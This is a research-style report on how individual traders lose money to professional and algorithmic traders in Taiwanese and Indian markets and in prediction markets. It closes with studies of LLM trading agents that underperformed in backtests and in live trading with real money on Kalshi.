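*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) uses the complete trading history of all investors in Taiwan from 1995 to 1999. Trading cost individuals as a group 3.8 percentage points of return a year. Their losses were equivalent to 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP, or 2.8% of total personal income.

Only about 27% of the loss came from bad trades, in which people bought shares that went on to do worse than the ones they sold. Another 7% came from moving money in and out of the market at the wrong times. The other 66% was commissions (32%) and tax on share sales (34%), which individuals paid no matter who was on the other side of their trades.

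*Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, from UC Davis, reports that institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year from trading and that foreign institutions made about half of those profits. Nearly all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, the kind that takers place.

According to Aldridge, high-frequency firms took over market making only in the late 2000s. People were therefore losing to professionals in much the same way before fast algorithms, so the speed and automation of today's trading may explain little of what individuals lose to algorithms.

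### Nearly nine in ten lose in India

The fullest recent evidence comes from *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), a study by two officials at India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). It covers futures and options on Indian shares and share indices. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of individual traders lost money after costs, and the average trader lost about ₹117,000 (roughly $1,300).

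A bet can be fair even if most people lose, as long as the winners' gains offset the losses. In a fair lottery where one ticket in eight wins, the average winner gains seven times what the average loser loses. In India there were also about seven losers for every winner, but the average winner gained only ₹122,000, while the average loser lost ₹147,000.

The share of traders who lose money also rises with the period measured, from 87.7% over one year to 91.0% over two and 95.6% over five. This may be because each trade loses a little on average, so luck matters less the longer people trade. It may also be because losing traders quit and newcomers replace them.

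Individuals lost money on options in all eight quarters of the two years, including one in which India's main share index gained 9%. On futures, they lost money when the market fell but usually made money when it rose, which suggests that most were betting on a rise. Options accounted for 92% of their losses.

Figures from other countries are similar. Patankar and Rath cite a Brazilian study of people who began day trading index futures, buying and selling them within the same day. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97% lost money.

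### Two totals for the same losses

The SEBI study gives two figures for individuals' total losses in the year to March 2026, ₹722 billion (72,243 crore) and ₹917 billion (91,685 crore).

The first figure covers all 8.77 million individual traders and leaves out brokerage, exchange fees and taxes. The second includes those costs but covers only customers of 15 large brokers, about 90% of the total. The study's annex gives the 15-broker sample's losses before costs, so readers can reconcile the two figures.

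| | Traders | Loss before costs | Costs | Loss after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the 15 brokers | 7.86 million | ₹669 billion | ₹248 billion | ₹917 billion |
| All individuals | 8.77 million | ₹722 billion | about ₹310 billion | about ₹1,030 billion |

The costs in the second row are an estimate. Patankar and Rath suggest multiplying the sample's costs by 1.25, because the cost data cover only about 80% of the turnover. Scaling up the sample's loss after costs gives nearly the same total, about ₹1,020 billion.

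Other traders therefore received about 70% of what individuals lost, compared with roughly a quarter in Taiwan. One likely reason is that traders who use options for quick bets pay the bid-ask spread repeatedly. The spread is part of the loss before costs because it is built into trade prices.

### Who gained

Before costs, the other groups' gains match the individuals' losses almost exactly.

| Gain or loss before costs, ₹ billion | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
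|---|---|---|
| Proprietary firms, which trade their own money | +460 | +445 |
| Foreign investors | +311 | +139 |
| Companies, trusts and others | +104 | +81 |
| Partnerships | +47 | +30 |
| Mutual funds | +56 | +26 |
| Banks, insurers and other domestic institutions | +1 | +2 |
| Individuals | −979 | −722 |

Over the two years, 99% of the profits of proprietary firms and foreign investors went to what the study calls "algo entities". An algo entity is any trader that placed at least one order by algorithm during the year, so the figure does not show that algorithms earned nearly all the money. A firm whose staff made every decision and used a program once, to split up a large order, would count. In the year to March 2026, 323 of 693 proprietary firms and 372 of 432 foreign investors met the definition. All of the mutual funds' profits also went to algo entities, though few people would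 call a mutual fund an algorithmic trader.

About 15% of individuals also count as algo entities, partly because brokers' software automatically closes some customers' positions near the end of the day. These individuals lost ₹517 billion over the two years, or 30% of all individual losses.

The ten proprietary firms with the highest turnover accounted for about 75% of all proprietary firms' profits and about 85% of their options trading, so they did not earn unusually much per rupee traded. One would expect this of market makers, whose earnings depend on volume, and Patankar and Rath describe proprietary firms as the market's main providers of liquidity.

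### What a loss to an algorithm does not show

The gap between buying and selling prices could account for the whole loss. According to the study's turnover figures, individuals made up about 37% of the roughly ₹191 trillion of options traded in the year. They lost ₹661 billion on options before costs, or a little under ₹1 for every ₹100 of options they bought and resold. If an option costs ₹20 and the gap is ₹0.20, a customer who buys and immediately resells loses 1%. A market maker on the other side earns that 1% without forecasting anything.

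Sellers of options also charge for risk. Suppose an index stands at 25,000 and an option expiring that afternoon pays ₹1 for every point the index finishes above 25,050. If it sells for ₹20, the seller earns at most ₹20 but loses ₹280 if the index jumps to 25,350. Sellers who dislike that risk will ask for more than the average payout, so buyers lose on average even when nobody has made a mistake, just as people who insure their houses do.

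That defence applies only to people who have holdings to insure. At the end of March 2026, 35% of the people who had traded in the previous two years owned no shares or share funds. Patankar and Rath think that derivatives trading by people with small holdings looks more like speculation than protection. Such traders make a predictable error by trading too often, because they pay the spread and the risk charge each time.

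The Indian data show who gained but not how. Trade-by-trade records could help distinguish between the possible explanations. If prices usually stay about the same after a firm sells to an individual, the firm is earning the spread. If prices tend to fall, the firm either had information the individual lacked or had learned when individuals overpay.

### Small accounts and same-day options

The losses fall heavily on people with little invested. Over the two years, 78% of traders held less than ₹100,000 (about $1,100) in shares and share funds, and they took 70% of the losses. In the second year, they lost an average of about ₹100,000 each, nearly ten times their average holding. Their annual turnover in derivatives averaged more than 1,600 times that holding, although the turnover figure includes the full face value of futures contracts.

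People with holdings under ₹100,000 and turnover above ₹10 million made up 13% of all traders but accounted for 52% of all losses.

SEBI counted holdings at the end of each year, after the losses, and some people may have sold shares to cover the losses. The count also leaves out savings accounts and property. So the figures do not prove that people started out poor, or that having a small portfolio makes someone trade badly.

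Much of this trading takes place in the last hours of an option's life. Same-day options, which traders buy or sell on the day they expire, made up 38% of turnover in index options in the year to March 2022 and 70% in the year to March 2025. They are cheap, and their prices change sharply with small moves in the index. In the example above, a 0.4% rise in the index turns ₹20 into ₹50, while a rise of less than 0.2% makes the option worthless. Same-day options also suit traders who bet against mistaken buyers, because these traders only have to wait a few hours for the price to match the payout.

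From November 2024, SEBI allowed each exchange to offer weekly options on only one index and raised the minimum contract size. The share of turnover from same-day contracts fell to 59% the following year. Index options accounted for 78% of individuals' losses after costs, but the study does not break losses down by time to expiry, so it does not show how much people lost on same-day contracts.

### How much speed takes

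Fast algorithms can also profit by being first, a practice economists call latency arbitrage. Suppose share futures rise in Chicago, so a share that a market maker in London is offering for £10.00 is now worth £10.01. Every fast firm sees this at almost the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while others try to buy, and because the exchange handles messages one at a time, whoever's message arrives first wins.

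Ordinary trading records leave out messages that arrive too late, so they don't show when traders race for the same trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. Shares in the hundred largest companies averaged about 537 races a day per company, or roughly one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about a fifth of all trading in these shares.

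The average race was worth only about £2. The winnings came to about 0.5 basis points of all trading outside the races, or 50 pence on a £10,000 order. Traders in these shares paid an average effective spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimated that removing the races would make trading 17% cheaper. An exchange could do this by collecting orders for a moment and processing them together. The researchers estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets. That matters to large investors, but the researchers thought the cost too small for ordinary households to worry about.

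This cost is far smaller than the 1% that Indian options traders lost, although the two markets are very different and the London study did not cover options. Speed profits also do not depend on anyone's misjudgement, because the market maker's offer was sensible until a moment earlier. The market maker may well be another algorithm.

Six firms won 82% of the races in London, and AI agents built on language models are unlikely to join them. If an agent needed one second to respond, its response time would be at least 100,000 times the usual winning margin. It could easily lose money to faster firms, however, if it posted offers and was slow to withdraw them. Firms outside the top six posted 58% of the offers that race winners took.

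### When Canada made algorithms pay for messages

If fast algorithms profit mainly at the expense of small investors, restricting them should help those investors. Canada's market regulator created something close to an experiment in April 2012, when it began charging traders for every message they sent, including orders they cancelled. The charge was only about a fiftieth of a cent per message, but high-frequency market makers send enormous numbers of them. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found that high-frequency firms' daily message traffic fell by about 20%.

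Small investors gained nothing from it, according to two versions of a study. *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012) reported that bid-ask spreads rose by 13% and that retail traders paid effective spreads 9% larger. The November 2013 draft, *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013), reported that spreads rose by 9% but that retail traders paid no more when they accepted other people's offers, though their returns fell on the offers they posted themselves.

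The 2013 draft argues that market makers who update prices less often are more likely to have outdated prices when news arrives, so they widen the spread. Canadian brokers had to send retail orders to public markets instead of filling them in-house, so retail traders were exposed to the change. The two versions disagree about the size of the harm and which orders suffered, so the evidence is stronger on the direction of the effect than on its size. In the 2013 draft, institutions earned more on orders that accepted others' offers, so curbing algorithms did help some traders.

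Longer-run data from the Toronto Stock Exchange roughly match what the competition view predicts for shares, which is that errors persist but other traders earn less from them. In *The Impact of High Frequency Traders on Retail and Institutional Traders*, Malinova, Park and Riordan found that retail traders lost money on orders that executed immediately. These losses closely followed the bid-ask spread and shrank between 2006 and 2012. Malinova and Riordan (2013) found that high-frequency traders' profits declined over the same years, while retail traders continued to lose within the trading day.

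### Individuals who do well

Some individuals make money. Investment Executive reports that the Taiwan study's economists also found evidence that day trading can be profitable for people who put in the time to build superior skills, although amateurs lose. Kelley and Tetlock (2013), cited by Malinova and colleagues, found that shares tend to do better after retail traders buy more of them than they sell. One possible reason is that small investors who make an offer and wait buy from institutions in a hurry to sell, and earn a return for waiting. The Taiwan study is consistent with this, since individuals lost almost nothing on orders that were not aggressive.

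Ivo Welch's *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd* (2022) found that a portfolio based on the stocks held by users of Robinhood, an American trading app, had positive alpha from mid-2018 to mid-2020. But the data recorded how many users held each stock, not how much they held, how often they traded or what they did in options. This does not contradict the Indian results, because people can choose decent shares and still lose by trading them too often.

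An algorithm that treated every retail order as a mistake would therefore sometimes be wrong. Its best targets would be specific habits, such as buying same-day options many times a day.

### Leaving and arriving

The number of people trading Indian derivatives fell by 18%, from 10.6 million in the year to March 2025 to about 8.8 million the following year, the first fall in a decade. Among customers of the 15 brokers it fell by 20%. Of the 10.6 million, 43% did not trade the following year. About 2.1 million newcomers arrived, half as many as two years earlier, and some 600,000 former traders came back.

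SEBI's restrictions and a higher transaction tax took effect shortly before the fall, but Patankar and Rath caution that they have not shown that either caused it. Experience did not seem to help those who stayed. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of people who had traded in an earlier year lost money, compared with 87.8% of newcomers, and the returning traders lost more than twice as much each.

In the ecological illustration, exploiters' lasting income depended on how much new money mistaken traders brought in. The Indian figures suggest that the amount of money traders bring matters more than the number of traders. Proprietary firms' profits fell by only 3% while the number of individual traders fell by 18%, because most of those who left had traded small amounts. The number with annual turnover below ₹10,000 fell by 37%, while the number with turnover above ₹100 million rose by 3%. First-time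 traders made up only 12% of individuals' losses after costs, so most of the money came from people who had traded before and were still willing to put more in. By March 2026, average daily turnover in index options was 87% higher than when the restrictions began.

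## Who wins and who loses in prediction markets

The Indian records show who lost money on options, but not whether the options were overpriced. Researchers can check for overpricing in prediction markets because the contracts settle, usually within days or weeks. They can gather thousands of contracts that sold for 5 cents and count how many paid out. If only 3 in 100 did, the buyers paid too much.

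Polymarket and Kalshi, the two biggest venues, publish different records. Polymarket's trades are public, so anyone can follow an account from its first bet to its last, although one person may run several accounts. Kalshi does not release account-level data (Pew Research Center, 2026), but each of its trade records shows which side accepted the offer, so researchers can work out what makers and takers earned.

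### A few accounts take most of the profit

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion, made between November 2022 and March 2026 and released as the dataset *Polymarket Users* (2026). Among users who made money, the top 1% captured 76.5% of the profits. About 40% of users have made money, according to *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an article by three of the economists in Investments & Wealth Review. The top 1% of them would be roughly 10,000 of the 2.48 million accounts in the data.

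Older versions of these figures still circulate. The abstract in HEC Paris' *Who Wins and Who Loses In Prediction Markets?* (2026) gave the same 76.5% for the top 1% of all users. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, reported from an April draft that the top 1% took 84% of the gains and that 70.8% of users lost money.

Two later counts found even more concentration. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) covered 1.54 million accounts that traded on Polymarket in 2026, up to 17 October. The other, which CBS News reported in *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms*, covered bets on the November 2026 elections, on which the top accounts made about $23 million.

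| | Group at the top | Share of all profits | Accounts that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akey and colleagues, 2022 to March 2026 | 1% of profitable accounts | 76.5% | up to about 60% |
| Jia and Sun, 2026 to 17 October | 1% of all accounts | 89.2% | 68.7% |
| CBS News, 2026 midterms | 1% of accounts | 91% | more than half |

Concentration on this scale does not prove skill. Suppose 1,000 people each spend $10 on fairly priced 1-cent contracts, each on a different event. About ten of them win $990 and everyone else loses $10, so the top 1% take all the profit by luck. Profits are even more concentrated when people stake different amounts.

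A better test is whether the same accounts keep winning. Akey and colleagues describe monthly performance as "modestly persistent" but add that this may reflect sample selection rather than skill. For example, people who lose heavily in one month might stop trading, leaving mostly survivors in the next month's figures. A good record can also mislead. Jia and Sun used simulations to test a method for identifying skilled accounts. When the method treated bets on related events as independent, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the accounts it picked had no skill. When it accounted for the connections, only about 0.5% had none.

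Akey and colleagues found that successful traders post offers that turn out well once the event is settled, while unsuccessful ones accept offers already on the order book. Posting offers doesn't guarantee success, though, because the accounts that lost the most also did it. If the price rises while a trader's offer to sell is still open, someone may buy the contract at the old price.

According to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*, sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who win consistently, but Polymarket does not. Anyone can therefore compete to profit from other traders' mistakes on Polymarket, while a bookmaker that bans skilled bettors keeps the profit from its customers' mistakes for itself.

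### Long shots on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues measured the favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. For 46,282 contracts, they compared the last price, and prices at daily intervals up to ten days earlier, with the outcome. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned small positive returns.

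Percentage losses on low-priced contracts make the pricing error look bigger than it is. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is overpriced by only 2 cents, but its buyer loses 40% of the stake on average. Fees also take a larger share of the stake on low-priced contracts. Kalshi charged takers 0.07 × price × (1 − price), with the price in dollars, which is about 6.7% of the stake on a 5-cent contract and 0.35% on a 95-cent one. Prices also come in whole cents, so a contract with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning still costs at least 1 cent. Some of the worst returns may come from such contracts, where the seller ties up 99 cents to earn less than 1 cent on average.

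The bias appeared in every calendar year and every subject the economists examined. It was about as strong in the busiest fifth of contracts as in most of the other fifths, which is some evidence against the view that competition removes such profits wherever there is enough money to attract it. The bias may have weakened in the first four months of 2025, when the estimated link between a contract's price and its profit was less than half as strong as in 2024, but that estimate is imprecise.

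Makers did better than takers, but on average both lost:

| | Makers | Takers |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, all contracts | −9.64% | −31.46% |
| Share of purchases at 10 cents or less | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| Fee during the sample | none | 7% × price × (1 − price) |

Like the minus 20% in the first section, these figures are averages of percentage returns, so they do not mean that takers lost 31% of their money. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. Takers lost less on expensive contracts than on cheap ones, but still lost money on average.

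Bürgi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which traders disagree about probabilities. People with the strongest opinions accept the price on offer (takers), while more moderate people post offers and wait (makers). Disagreement alone would let makers profit from takers, most of all on cheap contracts, but in the data makers who bought cheap contracts also lost money. The model fits only if traders in general overestimate small chances. The overestimate needed is modest, with people on average treating a 5% chance as about 9%.

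One reason nobody had removed the bias by betting against it is that the sums were small. Half of the contracts attracted less than about $9,000 in total, and in the inflation market from the first section, only $33.60 of "Yes" was on offer at the best price. The bets are also risky. The 2.6% return to makers on favourites has a standard deviation of 33%, so a trader would need about 650 unrelated bets of equal size for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that rational investors may not think this worth the risk, but the risk seems less likely to deter software that can make thousands of tiny bets than a person choosing a few. Their other suggestion is that people had not known about the bias, which is no longer true.

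### Long shots on Polymarket

The evidence from Polymarket is less consistent. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's estimate of a 19-cent loss on long shots, mentioned earlier, is imprecise. They also found that purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar. When they gave each contract equal weight, long shots lost 6.3%, but when they first grouped related contracts by event, such as all the candidates in one election, long shots gained 4.1%. The losses therefore come disproportionately from events with many contracts.

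Returns also depend on the subject of the bet. In politics and cryptocurrency, bets on long shots lost money and bets on favourites made money under both main calculations. In sports, long shots made money, so a program that sold every cheap contract on Polymarket would have made money from political bettors and lost money to sports bettors.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested whether some accounts habitually favour long shots. The tenth of accounts that had favoured them most strongly in the past made 26.6% of the following month's cheap purchases, so the habit is predictable. But these accounts lost about as much per dollar as everyone else who bought long shots. Experienced accounts and buyers who posted their own offers also lost money on long shots.

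This weakens the idea that AI traders could profit by studying individual accounts' histories. Knowing that an account favors long shots would help an AI predict how much it will buy, but the AI would earn no more per dollar from that account than from any other buyer of the same contract. Because the mistake is visible in the price, a simple rule based on prices might capture most of the available profit.

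### How makers profit from customers who know more

On 3 February 2026, Kalshi opened a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. The price of "Yes" was 62 cents. Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event in Miami, and fraternity brothers bought "No". The price of "Yes" fell to around 40 cents the next day, and Bezos did not attend. A market maker who sold "No" to the fraternity brothers was certain to lose on those trades, yet makers in this market earned $29,274 in total.

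Bartlett and the economist Maureen O'Hara explain how makers' gains from customers who guess wrong cover their losses to informed customers. Customers bought about 518,000 "Yes" contracts at an average of 19 cents, all of which became worthless, so makers collected about $98,000. Makers lost about $69,000 to customers who bought the other 370,000 contracts, all "No".

Bartlett and O'Hara found the same pattern across Kalshi's markets on a single person or company, such as whether a chief executive will resign. Customers who accepted offers bought "Yes" in about 60% of trades, while only about 31% of those trades were in markets that settled "Yes". Makers won on 63.4% of contracts, earning 16.34 cents each time, and lost 23.13 cents on each of the rest. Their average profit was

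0.634 × 16.34 − 0.366 × 23.13 ≈ 1.9 cents a contract.

Makers earned 0.82 cents per contract in markets on broad subjects such as inflation or share indices, where inside information is scarce. They earned more than twice as much per contract where they faced the best-informed customers.

This "Yes" bias, which an earlier analysis by Becker called an optimism tax, differs from the favourite-longshot bias in that it makes "Yes" too expensive even at middling prices. The two biases overlap because "Yes" is often the long shot. One plausible reason for the "Yes" bias is that people who bet on whether a celebrity will appear mostly want to bet that something will happen.

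For makers to stay in the market, the following has to hold:

spread income + (share of uninformed trades × overpayment) ≥ share of informed trades × loss on each.

Suppose 5 of every 100 contracts go to informed customers and the maker loses 30 cents on each, or $1.50 in total. If customers overpay by 3 cents on each of the other 95 contracts, the maker collects $2.85 and profits without earning anything from the spread. If those customers paid fair prices, the maker would need to earn 1.5 cents a contract from the spread to break even, but spreads on Kalshi can be as narrow as 1 cent.

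Unlike share dealers, makers on these venues mostly do not resell what they buy. Using the Polymarket data, Bartlett and O'Hara found that the median maker position stayed open in full until settlement. They compare the business to insurance, where the seller collects a premium and waits for the outcome.

Makers can also protect themselves from informed customers. In single-person and single-company markets, a run of orders on one side predicted losses for makers when prices were between 30 and 70 cents. A maker watching the order flow could pull back at such times, and software can do this in thousands of markets at once.

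Makers have earned only about $5 million in these markets since 2021, an average of 1.91 cents on 260 million contracts. They earned about $33 million in the broad markets, which are far busier. Nearly a quarter of the $5 million, $1.18 million, came from one market on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the same Super Bowl. He did not attend, and the average profit per contract would be considerably lower if he had.

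It is also unclear who these makers are. Kalshi has said that only about 5% of "bid matches" involve the big institutional market makers, and that the rest come from more than 2,000 smaller ones, some of them individuals. That is hard to reconcile with Davis-Diver's description of the makers as mostly sophisticated institutions, though Kalshi has an interest in the answer. Several of the largest share-trading firms stayed away, partly because they could not hedge their positions.

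### Returns by number of trades

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) is a rare look at individual traders' results on Kalshi. The company gave Crane and Strumpf anonymised trader records from its election markets for the month before the 2024 US election, and they sorted the traders by how often they traded.

| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Return after fees |
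|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The return is profit divided by all the money a group traded, so an account that traded its balance many times over could earn far more than 1.5% on that balance. Only the most active group made money, and its traders averaged more than 150 trades a day. Crane and Strumpf take this to mean that they were watching the market continuously or trading by algorithm.

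This ranking isn't a general rule, because most of the money depended on one event. People who traded once put 73% of their presidential money on Kamala Harris, while the heaviest traders put 64% of theirs on Donald Trump. If Harris had won, the one-trade group would probably have had the best return in the table. The smaller gap between the middle groups may be a better guide to how much inexperience costs traders.

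The most frequent traders earned the most, unlike in shares or Indian options, where people who trade more often tend to pay more in costs. This is probably because the group includes professionals who collect the spread. Four-fifths of the money from people with more than 100 trades came from those who took both sides of the same contract. An ordinary bettor who traded as often by accepting offers would pay the spread each time.

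### Profits that do not come from mistakes

Some winners profit by changing the outcome. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who owns the contract can buy Bitcoin in the closing seconds and push the price above its starting level.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. When the contract had been priced near even odds, the Binance price reversed about a quarter of its late move within ten seconds, which would be odd if real news had caused the move. They classified the tenth of windows with the largest late surges, about 1,600, as manipulated.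 Contracts priced at 90 cents or more just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but they lost 34% of the time when a late surge ran against them.

Over about two months, 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts that traded the contract made $8.2 million in those windows, while retail traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues identified the 821 by their profits in the manipulated windows, so their gains there are unsurprising. The more informative result is that the same accounts only broke even the rest of the time.

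The strongest evidence came in August 2026, when Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price. The average was soon taken over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The late surges largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer decided outcomes. Another 921 accounts, identified in the same way, made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. The profits of accounts that had only been lucky would have fallen towards zero even under the old rules, so the change in trading on Binance is better evidence than the change in profits.

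Someone with an accurate view of Bitcoin's chances could still have lost to a person who moved the price. Traders can also lose to insiders without having misjudged anything. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a study by Mitts and Ofir that screened Polymarket for suspicious trading and estimated the unusual profits at about $143 million. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners. Still, the totals for who wins and who loses include profits from both manipulation and insider trading, which should be left out of any estimate of profits from human error.

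### The $583.5 million estimate

The Roosevelt Institute analysed more than 400 million Kalshi trades, from July 2021 to May 2026, and estimated that retail traders lost $583.5 million. Sports accounted for $371.6 million of this, or about 64%, although the Institute describes the share as more than two-thirds.

The estimate is the net loss of all takers, whom the Institute treats as retail traders. Many are, but takers also include the fraternity brothers who bought "No" on Bezos and professionals who spot and accept outdated offers. Their winnings reduce the total. If ordinary takers lost $700 million and skilled takers won $116.5 million from the same makers, the estimate would still be $583.5 million. Some ordinary people also post offers, and the estimate counts their results on the makers' side. The true retail loss could therefore be higher or lower.

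The Institute's own estimate and the other Kalshi evidence show money going from takers to makers, although the Institute at one point mistakenly describes the transfer as going the other way.

The estimated loss is believable. It is about 1.8 cents per dollar of the $32 billion traded, close to the 0.82 to 1.91 cents per contract that Bartlett and O'Hara found in their narrower set of markets. It also fits with Kalshi's admission, which the Institute reports, that nearly three times as many of its users lose money as make it.

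It is less clear whether prediction-market users lose more than other gamblers. The Institute cites a study in which the median prediction-market user lost 8% of the money they bet, compared with 5% for the median sportsbook user. FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026), summarising a Washington Post analysis of Polymarket, reports that users lose at roughly the same rate as online gamblers. The Kalshi figures are now harder to update because the company that hosted the public data ended free access to the detailed tables on 15 May 2026 and now charges $40,000.

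### Automated accounts and AI

These studies show that many buyers overpay in predictable ways and that a small number of very active accounts make most of the money. Several also suggest that these accounts are automated. FlowingData reports that many of the big winners on Polymarket appeared to be professionals who placed thousands or millions of bets automatically.

The trading records do not support the conclusion that these accounts are AI traders. An ordinary trading algorithm that follows its owner's rules can place thousands of orders a day, and an AI agent that reads the news before each bet could leave the same record on the blockchain.

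The timing suggests that ordinary algorithms explain at least part of the record. Kalshi's long shots were already overpriced in 2021, before language models could trade, and its heaviest users were making money in the autumn of 2024, so traders did not need AI to profit from the bias.

AI may still contribute indirectly. The Roosevelt Institute cites a Wall Street Journal report on a firm that spent more than $200,000 a year on data feeds and "AI coding agents and servers". The firm could be using the agents to write conventional trading algorithms faster and more cheaply, without having a model choose the bets.

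## How autonomous AI traders have performed, and the mistakes they make

Trading records rarely identify AI agents, so researchers have run their own, which also lets them see what each agent read before it traded. Most of these agents have lost money or earned less than the market. Some have also made the same human errors that AI traders are supposed to profit from.

### Profits from tomorrow's news

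The usual test of a trading agent is a backtest, which replays past prices and news and lets the agent trade on them. Backtests can produce profits that nobody could have earned, as Wang (2026) showed in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. (Beta measures how closely a portfolio moves with the market.)

Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline reports good results, and bets against it after bad results. On 2026 data, the rule appeared to earn 32 basis points a trade, or $32 on $10,000. But the backtest matched headlines to prices by date alone. The US stock market closes at 4 p.m., and many companies publish their results just afterwards, so the rule could react to a 4:05 headline by buying at the 4:00 price. When Wang released each headline only at the minute of its publication and made the rule trade at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points a trade.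 All of the apparent profit had come from the 178 headlines published after the close, and the other trades had lost money overall.

A language model may also have memorized what happened next, because its training text describes past markets. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a mid-size OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

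### Ninety-one runs without a significant alpha

Wang built a benchmark that guards against both problems. It replays the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to early November 2026, when prices mostly rose. An agent starts with $100,000 and trades 56 large US stocks once every five trading days, after reading prices, indicators and recent headlines. It trades through each period twice, once with real names and dates and once with both disguised.

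Six models completed 91 runs. Wang compared each run's return with what the agent would have earned just by holding the market and leaning towards small companies, fast-growing companies or recent winners. These exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run's remaining return, or alpha, was statistically distinguishable from zero.

A single run could easily fail to reveal some skill, because a year of daily returns gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points on alpha, so only an alpha of roughly 14% a year or more would be clearly distinguishable from zero. The average over all the runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so any positive edge is probably very small.

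The table compares the agents with an S&P 500 index fund and with a textbook rule that buys stocks whose prices are trending upwards. The agents' figures come from the disguised runs.

| Total return | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, lowest to highest average | +0.9% to +25.4% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

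The agents lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they kept more than half of their money in cash. But they handled cash badly in 2020. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

The agents chose stocks no better than chance. Wang replaced each of their 9,101 buys and sells with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. Over the twenty trading days after each trade, the stocks they bought beat the S&P 500 by 1.01%, and the ones they sold beat it by 0.94%.

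The five models that traded regularly all preferred stocks with very positive news, and often those with unusually heavy trading, as small investors do. The news score in the prompt had almost no relation to the following week's returns, probably because prices had already adjusted by the time the agents could trade. Two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed their headlines or replaced them with another company's.

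The agents were much better at following instructions. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold at least 30% cash when the market looked uncertain or risky, and the share of its portfolio in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. Wang concluded that people who build agents should supply the profitable idea themselves. Someone who had measured a human bias could give an agent a rule for exploiting it, but an ordinary trading algorithm could follow the same rule.

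### Real money on Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction markets should suit AI agents better than large stocks do, because many of their contracts are neglected. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to 30.8% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

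Trading costs may explain much of this. The agents' orders filled immediately at the prices on offer, so they were takers. Zhang and colleagues note that spreads were often 2 to 5 cents. Suppose an agent buys a contract at 50 cents and, with the market unchanged, sells it at 48. If Kalshi still charged the taker fee described earlier, the two fees would add about 3.5 cents, and the agent would lose 5.5 cents in total, or 11% of its stake. An agent could put at most 15% of its account into one market. Fifteen such round trips at that size would cost it about 22% of its money, even if none of its forecasts were wrong.

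The prompt may have encouraged this. It described two ways to make money, betting on outcomes and trading price movements before settlement. It called the second market making, even though the agents paid the spread instead of earning it.

The AI traders also forecast poorly. During the first five weeks, the most accurate model won 51.9% of the bets it held to settlement and the least accurate won 15.4%. Win rates are a rough measure, because a bet bought at 10 cents needs to win only slightly more than one time in ten to make a profit, but the models' ranking by win rate closely matched their ranking by return. The amount of research a model did had no clear relation to its results.

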